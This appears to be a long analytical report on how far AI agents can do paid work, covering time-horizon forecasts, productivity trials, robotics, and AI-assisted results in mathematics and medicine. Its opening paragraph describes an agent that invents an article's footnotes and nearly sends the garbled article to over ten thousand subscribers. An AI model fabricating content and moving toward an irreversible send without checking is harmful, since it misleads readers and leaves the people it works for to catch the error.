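The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes the researcher about two hours but requires very little thought. One agent had trouble selecting the text. Another copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The 50% date for this task was mid-2028, later than for the complex website.

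How hard a task was for people was therefore a poor guide to when AI would manage it. The researcher pointed to METR's finding that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, but growing about equally fast. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about three years at two doublings a year. By this measure, AI that could do a software engineer's work would arrive about three years before AI that could do equally long tasks by clicking through ordinary office programs.

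Agents may match people sooner than these dates suggest. The researcher expected a time horizon of about a day by the end of 2026, but METR estimated Opus 4.6's at about half a day in the same month as the forecast, and agents have since become much better at using computers. Yet in November, none of the six models Epoch tested met its standard for an employee on any task in its newer test, which included writing and interactive tools.

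An AI that could do all three tasks still couldn't do the whole job. Epoch's staff, for example, used to prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. If AI writes better questions, the staff's most valuable contribution becomes asking good follow-up questions. The researcher expects to hand over large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029 and to keep working for several years after. People who list a job's current tasks and predict when AI will be able to do them will tend to expect full automation too early, because they leave out the work that becomes important later.

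### Physical work

Whether agents could match people across most paid work depends on how much of that work is physical. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that 37% of US jobs, paying 46% of all wages, could be done entirely from home. An AI that could do all of those jobs and no others would fall short of most paid work, whether measured by wages or by number of jobs. The other 54% of wages is an upper limit on the share paid for physical work, since many of the remaining jobs include desk work, such as writing a patient's notes or preparing a building quote.

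Robots have begun to benefit from the same kind of AI models. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π*0.6 model could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso on a professional machine. The model learned from demonstrations, people's corrections and its own practice. This training method more than doubled the robots' output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failure rate. The progress is rapid, but it was on particular tasks that the robots had practised. In a job such as plumbing, the pipes are different at almost every visit, and a mistake can flood a kitchen.

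Practice is also slower for robots than for software agents. A company can run thousands of copies of a coding agent at once and have a program check the results, whereas a robot has to fold each shirt in real time, and a person may have to reset the shirt between attempts. Simulations help, but they have to reproduce how cloth, water and worn screws behave.

An automated AI researcher could design better simulations and more efficient training methods, so a breakthrough in 2027 would probably bring capable robots closer too. Robots would still spread more slowly than office software, which can reach millions of computers within days of its release, because factories have to make each robot and owners have to buy, install and repair it. Even if the necessary AI arrived very early, it would take years of manufacturing before robots could do most physical work.

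## How much do agents help when people use them at work?

AI agents now probably speed up many of the people who use them, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. In METR's trials with software developers, the estimates changed from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to time savings of 4% to 18% in a follow-up. The follow-up was hard to run, partly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. AI companies report much larger changes among their own staff, but most of their figures count activity or finished tasks, which can grow much faster than useful output.

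### Trials with software developers

In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools and recorded how long the work took. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

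The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, since the best models at the time had time horizons of only an hour or two. The setting was also unfavourable to AI, because people who have worked on a project for years already know where everything is, and explaining a change to an AI tool can take longer than making it.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

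METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because of which tasks and people were missing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI reduces the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

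METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured. The developers' reluctance to give up AI also suggests a larger gain, but only weakly, because the first trial showed that people can like a tool that slows them down.

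### What a better model adds

One way to avoid the problem of missing tasks is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training for an existing AI model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

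This compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 was already making people faster, the total gain from Fable 5 is larger than 1.8 times. But the task suits agents unusually well, because a script's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that work.

Evidence from ordinary programming is less encouraging. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most affected Claude Code users went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. According to an AI-generated article, Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), losing Fable 5 barely affected how many code changes developers got merged (accepted into a project). Five model upgrades during 2026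 didn't reliably raise the number either. Starting to use a coding agent at all made a much bigger difference.

The two findings are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers who lost Fable 5 gave up less than the gap METR measured. Code changes also have to pass review, which a better model doesn't necessarily speed up. And counting merged changes doesn't measure increases in their quality or difficulty.

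AI-written code needs review even when it passes automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Some of these changes might need only small corrections, but someone has to find the problems first.

### Speed and value

People can become much faster at some tasks without producing much more value. In a May survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts even the lower figures because people have badly misjudged their own speed before.

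Part of the gap comes from people changing what they do. METR distinguishes the gain on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. Suppose an analyst spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on meetings and advice and four hours building one data dashboard, and an agent cuts the dashboard time to 24 minutes. The old week's work now takes 36.4 hours, so the analyst does it 1.1 times as fast.

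But now that dashboards are quick to make, the analyst spends 20 hours a week making 50 of them and only 20 hours on everything else. Without the agent, the same work would take 220 hours, so the analyst is 5.5 times as fast. The gain in value is likely between 1.1 and 5.5 times, and probably much nearer 1.1, because the analyst didn't think the other 49 dashboards were worth making when each took half a day.

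Figures for lines of code have the same problem. Anthropic said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied coding agents alone were making individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

### Work outside software

Good field experiments outside programming mostly involve AI assistants, not agents that work alone. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced workers gained the most, while the most experienced worked only slightly faster and at slightly lower quality. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and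 colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI came up with product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it.

The most useful evidence on whole pieces of work comes from Upwork. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Experts wrote five to 20 requirements for each job, and an agent completed the job only if it met all the critical and important ones. When an agent failed, an expert could explain which requirements it had missed and let it try again.

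Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs alone and 51.2% after one round of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 19.9% to 32.3%, and GPT-5 from 19.6% to 33.5%. Claude's results varied a lot by type of work.

| Kind of work | Claude alone | After one round of expert feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software development | 68% | 84% |
| Data science and analytics | 64% | 93% |
| Engineering and architecture | 56% | 60% |
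| Writing | 51% | 61% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% | 47% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% | 42% |
| Administrative support | 21% | 27% |
| Translation | 17% | 33% |

The large jump in data science represents only four more successes, because the category had just 14 jobs. Agents did badly at administrative support, even though many companies expect to automate it first. In one sample job, the agent had to pick out the US-based companies from a spreadsheet of mobile apps and find two to four marketing contacts at each. It failed both alone and with an expert's help, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. The instructions were easy to write, but finding the right contacts takes a lot of searching, and these agents couldn't search the web.

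Upwork's study included only simple, clearly defined, fixed-price jobs and left out the complex work that makes up most of its business. This helps explain why Claude's 39.8% is so far above the 2.5% that the best agent scored on the Remote Labor Index at about the same time. But the study also put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them only basic tools for reading attachments and saving files, and newer models would do better.

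It is also unclear how much the experts contributed. Yi and colleagues didn't let the agents retry the failed jobs without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from having another attempt. The reviewers were also among Upwork's best-rated freelancers, and a company that assigned the reviews to whoever was free might see less improvement. The runs with feedback took about 14.5 minutes on average, compared with 3.6 minutes for the agents alone.

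### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed figures on everyday delegation come from OpenAI, which tracks how its research staff use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results of the company's November report. In October, agents working without human intervention finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

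Success depended heavily on the type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported an estimated rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly means noticing when something has gone wrong and raising the alarm or restarting a job. Serving code can fail in more ways because it has to be correct, very fast and compatible with many other systems.

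OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work could still save most of the day, but only if somebody notices when it needs help.

Researchers have come to rely on agents. By October, the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is good evidence that agents help, since people presumably stopped coming because they were getting their problems solved elsewhere.

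OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. This is close to the value gains in METR's survey, but it is also a guess about a hypothetical choice.

### What a company can learn from its own data

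A big advantage of OpenAI's records over a benchmark is that they come from tasks people wanted done. They can show which tasks researchers trust agents with, where the agents fail and how often people have to step in. But OpenAI has no comparable group of researchers who work without them, so the records can't show how quickly the research would have gone without agents.

A success rate can also rise because people delegate different tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 20% of the delegated tasks are easy, the success rate is 22%. If people learn what agents are good at and the easy share rises to 60%, the success rate becomes 46%, even though the agents haven't improved.

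This probably doesn't explain all of the actual rise. Newer models do much better on fixed tests, and OpenAI's September report said that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. But monitoring, which agents do well, had also grown. The mix of tasks changed enough that nobody can tell from the totals how much the agents improved.

OpenAI's measure of success adds more uncertainty. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded and how long a person would have taken, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, the reported success rate is too high. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

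OpenAI's staff are not typical workers. Many know how the agents were built, and staff can use the agents almost without limit. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. The heaviest users' costs reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in TechRadar. Another employer would need a large gain from each worker to justify spending that much. OpenAI also sells these agents, so it benefits when they look useful, although it did publish complaints from its staff about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop".

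### From a faster step to a faster job

When an agent speeds up one step of a job, the whole job speeds up by less, as with the AI researchers who spend only half their time coding. Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on a report, five on data analysis and five on agreeing the question with the client, interpreting the results and presenting them. If an agent makes the analysis five times as fast, the analysis takes one hour and the whole report takes six. The consultant then finishes the report 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 times as fast.

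The unchanged steps now take five of the six hours. Making the analysis another five times as fast would save only 48 minutes. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and limit further progress.

Checking reduces the gain further, as it did in the GDPval estimates. If the consultant spends an extra hour checking the agent's analysis, the report takes seven hours and the gain falls from 67% to 43%. If checking takes four hours, there is no gain.

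When different people do different steps, the slowest step can limit the whole team's output. Imagine a team that writes ten code changes a day and has enough reviewers to check ten. Agents raise the number written to 50, but the team still merges only ten, so the review queue grows by 40 a day. Better models that raised the number to 100 would only make the queue grow faster. This could be one reason why Hua found so little effect when developers lost access to Fable 5.

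The team can respond by moving programmers to review or letting agents check the simpler changes. Agents can also work while a person does something else. If the consultant spends ten minutes instructing the agent and does other work for the rest of its hour, the report takes five hours and ten minutes of human time, a gain of 94% before counting the time spent checking. Most companies are still working out how to organise this, so the gains from today's agents could keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving.

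Missing context is harder to fix. An agent may not know that a client dislikes a certain supplier, or that an odd-looking line of code prevents a fault that nobody wrote down. Someone who has to explain all this each time may prefer to do the task alone. Companies can write down more of this knowledge, and agents with good memory could learn some of it on the job, but people often don't realise what the agent doesn't know until it makes a mistake.

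How much those mistakes cost determines which work is worth delegating. Yi and colleagues compare methods by their expected net value:

expected net value = success rate × value of the job − cost of the method

A more reliable but more expensive method is the better choice once the job is worth more than

break-even value = difference in cost ÷ difference in success rate

Suppose an attempt by Claude costs $2 alone and $22 with expert feedback. At the success rates in the Upwork study, feedback is worthwhile on jobs worth more than about $175, which is the extra $20 divided by the 0.114 increase in success rate. If a freelancer charges $150 and succeeds 95% of the time, hiring the freelancer is the best choice for jobs worth more than about $290. For a $200 job, the best choice is the agent with feedback, which has an expected net value of about $80, compared with $40 for the freelancer.

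The formula assumes that a failure costs only the money spent on the attempt. If a failed $200 job also does $300 of damage, such as by sending customers a wrong figure, using the agent with feedback loses about $66 on average, while hiring the freelancer still gains $25. Expensive mistakes, like more valuable jobs, make reliability worth paying for. This is why a company might let an agent draft hundreds of product descriptions but keep people in charge of a single safety notice.

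### Adoption and national productivity

Use of agents is growing quickly from a very small base. Among the people at outside organisations who actively use ChatGPT or OpenAI's Codex, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). OpenAI also says the number of non-developer users at organisations grew 189-fold after August 2025, though it is easy to grow that fast from a few users.

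People who use agents give them a lot of work. Codex produced 63% of the output that organisations got from the two products, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That overstates its share of the useful work, because an agent produces a lot of text while it plans, writes code and corrects itself. In a sample of individual Codex users, about 70% had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would save a person more than an hour. This figure doesn't show how often they made such requests, because a single one was enough to be counted.

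These figures also cover only OpenAI's customers, so the share of all workers who use agents must be much smaller than 17% unless other products make up the difference. In February 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That is a lot for a single product, but programmers have adopted agents faster than people in most other fields.

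Even large gains for these users would be hard to see in labour productivity, the amount a country produces per hour worked. If workers who earn 10% of a country's wages get 20% more done with agents, national productivity rises by roughly 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Spread over two years, that is about 1% a year, and productivity growth can easily vary by that much from year to year for unrelated reasons.

Economists disagree about whether AI has already affected national productivity figures. A rise in productivity as AI spreads is suggestive, but productivity can also rise because companies cut staff or demand recovers. Building data centres raises output even if the people who use AI get no more done. Sceptics can also point out that workers may spend the time they save on breaks or on work that adds little value.

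People who expect large gains reply that new technology has been slow to show up in the statistics before. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Companies first had to train staff and reorganise their work. The hours spent on this count as a cost straight away, while the benefits come later, so a useful technology can lower measured productivity at first.

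Comparing companies or industries that use agents heavily with those that don't would be more informative than a national average. But the companies that adopt new tools first are often the best managed, so they might have pulled ahead even without agents.

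## Could agents help solve major scientific, medical and social problems?

National averages could also miss what many supporters of AI hope for most, which is that agents will solve problems people have been stuck on for decades. This has started to happen in mathematics, where AI models helped settle several famous questions in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. Progress in medicine is slower because a promising idea still has to go through laboratory tests and years of clinical trials. For problems such as poverty, people often know what would help but lack the money, staff or political agreement to do it.

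### Famous problems settled in 2026

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. For example, a ten-by-ten grid with neighbouring points one unit apart has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Other arrangements of 100 points have more, but Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that it can grow faster than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the result as a significant autonomous contribution by AI.

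By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about whether certain formulas can be reversed. The formula x² can't be, because 2 and −2 both give 4, so you can't tell from the 4 which number it came from. The conjecture states that a polynomial formula can always be reversed if it turns several coordinates into several new ones and stretches space by the same factor everywhere. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

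The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The error is about 130, and the hypothesis implies that it can't be more than about 550 at one million.

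Alpöge and the AI worked on the proof together. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

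The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A checker can't tell whether the final statement is the one mathematicians care about, so experts also had to confirm that, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out. Two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day.

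Mathematicians still lack an explanation of the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians value proofs partly because their ideas help to solve other problems, and extracting those ideas from 17 million lines of code may take a long time.

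These results are part of a much larger increase in solved problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI can do more than find counterexamples.

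The pace may not last, because the remaining problems could be harder. Frequent mentions also measure how much attention mathematicians pay to a problem, not its value to anyone else. Many researchers had long built on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the proof makes their work secure but doesn't immediately give engineers or doctors anything new to use.

### Why mathematics suits AI

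Mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or permits, and checking an answer can cost almost nothing. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) argues that this is why methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidate answers have worked so well in mathematics. But in biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Even an unreliable AI system is useful if its work is cheap to check, as with office tasks. Suppose one in 10,000 of a system's proposals is right. If a computer can check each one for a cent, finding a correct proposal costs about $100. If each check is a laboratory experiment that costs $1,000, finding one costs about $10 million.

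Generating the proposals has also become cheap. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the text its model generated to solve ten open problems would have cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem, at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure covers only the problems the model solved, and people then worked with the model to turn the arguments into papers. But even 100 times that cost, about $20,000 per problem, would be less than a mathematician's salary for the time many problems of this kind take.

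An experiment can also give the wrong answer. Suppose 1% of an AI system's biological hypotheses are true, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Testing 1,000 hypotheses would then give positive results for 8 of the 10 true ones and about 50 false ones, so only about one positive result in seven would be correct. Repeating the experiment on those 58 would leave about six true hypotheses and two or three false ones, but it would take more time and money. If an agent produces ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality, testing them all also produces ten times as many false positives for people to rule out.

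### Ideas that passed a laboratory test

Google's Co-Scientist shows that agents can now do part of the work of biology research, though people still do much of it. Its several agents, built on Google's Gemini model, propose hypotheses and improve them. A language model then judges the hypotheses against each other in a tournament. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that the system scores ideas by this internal judgement and has no step for designing experiments, so the hypotheses have to be tested outside it.

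In one such test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Expert scientists guided the work, chose which suggestions to test and tried them on leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory. The tests supported some of the suggestions. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) stresses that this is evidence for those particular hypotheses, but doesn't show that the drugs help patients or that the software can do experiments by itself. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in people because they don't reach the tumour or also harm healthy tissue.

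Agents are still well suited to finding new uses for existing drugs. Doctors already know a lot about these drugs' side effects, and evidence that one might treat leukaemia, for example, may be in a paper that no leukaemia researcher has read. *発見を導く経路*, a summary in the journal Nature that introduces two papers on multi-agent research assistants, identifies the limited amount people can read and absorb as an important constraint on research.

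Agents have designed new molecules too. In the Virtual Lab, language-model agents with different scientific roles held simulated meetings and designed nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, some did attach. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a person set the agenda, fixed the agents' software tools and ran the tests.

Researchers have begun to hand over the experiments as well. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (Zhang [张], 2026) describes a Google system that designs molecules, plans an experiment, runs it on a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to plan the next round. The software keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including how much liquid is in each container, and checks for problems such as collisions or empty containers before the robot moves. In one search for molecules that bind to the protein myoglobin, the system appeared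 to have found better candidates, but a control experiment showed that they weren't really recognising myoglobin. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

This false alarm is more informative than a simple success would have been, because it shows a system recovering from the kind of mistake that makes biology hard. But it recovered only because the experiment had a suitable control. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have built a similar system for studying brewer's yeast around a robot called Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that this system makes hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results with minimal human intervention.

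Robots can also speed up experiments. An earlier mobile robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days and made a light-driven catalyst six times as effective. This approach works when each experiment is short and people have already decided what to vary, but it can't speed up experiments that depend on slow biological processes, such as aging in mice.

### The most advanced AI-designed drugs

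Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the furthest along of the drugs for which AI both identified the biological target and designed the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and current drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine (2026) used one AI program to rank possible targets from data on diseased tissue, published papers and patents. TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, came top in one ranking. A second program generated molecules that might block it, and chemists made and tested them. People operated these specialised programs, so rentosertib is evidence about AI in drug discovery more than about independent agents.

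Getting from the target to a candidate ready for safety testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico says early discovery usually takes two and a half to four years. After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, the company tested the drug, rentosertib, on 71 patients in China. It randomly assigned them to take a placebo or the drug for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

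The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. According to AJMC, a health-care journal, patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml on average (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml (interval −116.1 to 75.6). Some patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea, and the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

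A difference of 119 ml is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. Combining the two margins of error gives an interval for the difference of roughly −11 to 248 ml, so the drug could have a large benefit or none. The Phase III trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, should settle this by comparing rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose.

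By a looser definition, another drug is further along. Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has finished trials in nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an approved drug that acts on the same protein. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes the gap partly to zasocitinib's more precise targeting.

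Schrödinger, the software company that helped to design zasocitinib, mainly credits physics. Its *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes large-scale calculations of how tightly each molecule would bind, although BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* calls the drug "AI-designed". The drug is good evidence that computers can help chemists improve on existing medicines, but weaker evidence for what AI agents can do.

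Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a candidate drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got past an early trial. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs have so far succeeded more often than others in Phase I but may lose that advantage in later trials. This pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing safe molecules that behave predictably in the body, which is mostly what Phase I tests, but isn't yet much better than other methods at choosing targets that matter in the disease.

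### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument for much faster progress is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a very large number of AI systems at least as good as top experts. In this scenario, AI does nearly everything biologists do, including inventing methods and directing experiments through robots or human assistants. Amodei predicts that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. The benefits he thinks this could bring include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases and eliminating most cancers (McCarty, *Levers for Biological Progress*).

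The argument depends on what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a task benefits from added intelligence when nothing else changes. He thinks the returns are high for a few discoveries, mostly new tools for measuring or changing living things. About one appears each year, and together they arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes.

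Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often. If they drive half of progress and the other half stays at its old pace, biology would advance 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, or 55 years in ten, which is just inside Amodei's range. This assumes that the extra discoveries are as useful as the earlier ones, and that people can turn them into treatments as fast as they arrive.

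Amodei acknowledges in the essay that intelligence can't remove every obstacle. Cells take time to grow, biological data are often poor, and it is hard to change one part of a complex living thing without affecting others. Institutions add delays, and the laws of physics are fixed. These limits, and the need for some experiments to wait for the results of others, make him very doubtful that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year. He expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace slower animal experiments.

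McCarty largely shares the ambition but argues that researchers would need to run experiments much faster and collect better data to achieve it. The two disagree more about how much brilliant AI scientists could help remove the bottlenecks than about what the bottlenecks are.

### If discovery became instant

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop: four to find a target and design the molecule, and eight for safety tests, clinical trials and approval. If AI made the first stage instant, the drug would still take eight years. It would reach patients in 2034 instead of 2038, which is a big improvement for them but only a 1.5-fold speed-up.

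AI could also help companies develop many more drugs at the same time. If they started testing ten times as many equally good candidates each year, and had enough patients and doctors to do so, ten times as many new drugs would eventually come out each year, but the first would still take eight years. This is why Amodei can expect a huge increase in progress even if each project still takes a while.

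Rentosertib's history suggests the later steps are already the main constraint. Each patient in the 71-person trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial ran from April 2023 to August 2024, according to Springer Nature Communities. Recruiting patients took most of that time. Two more years passed before the first patient joined Phase III. At the earlier pace, recruiting 320 patients for Phase III would take around five years, so the company will need more hospitals or much faster recruitment. Even if every patient joined on the first day, treatment would last a year.

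Optimists reply that better drugs would shorten the later steps too. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. A standard approximation for a trial that compares two groups is

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the usual spread (standard deviation) of results between patients. A drug with a d of 0.25 needs about 256 patients per group, while one that works twice as well needs only 64. AI could also find suitable patients faster, stop hopeless trials earlier and weed out weak candidates before anyone tests them on people. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators authorised in about nine months.

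Sceptics can answer that a small trial may show that a drug works without showing that it is safe. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3 in n people. Ruling out a serious reaction that affects one person in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works. Some effects also appear only after years of use. COVID-19 vaccines had unusual advantages that a drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years from now lacks: governments paid in advance, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and infections were so common that the difference between vaccine and placebo showed up quickly.

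Computer models of the body could one day replace some trials, but researchers can't trust a model until they have compared its predictions with what happens to real patients. For a new kind of drug, they may not have the data for this comparison. Regulators could accept more uncertainty by approving promising drugs early and monitoring patients afterwards. This would help people who have no other treatment, but also expose more people to drugs that turn out to be useless or harmful.

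If better candidates and faster trials cut the remaining eight years to four, the drug would arrive three times as fast as it does now. A tenfold speed-up would require the whole process to take about 14 months, close to the one year per drug that Amodei thinks is possible for treatments that work really well. The prediction is much more plausible for drugs that resemble a vaccine against a common infection than for drugs that treat slow diseases, at least until doctors have early signs, such as a blood test result, that reliably predict how patients will do years later.

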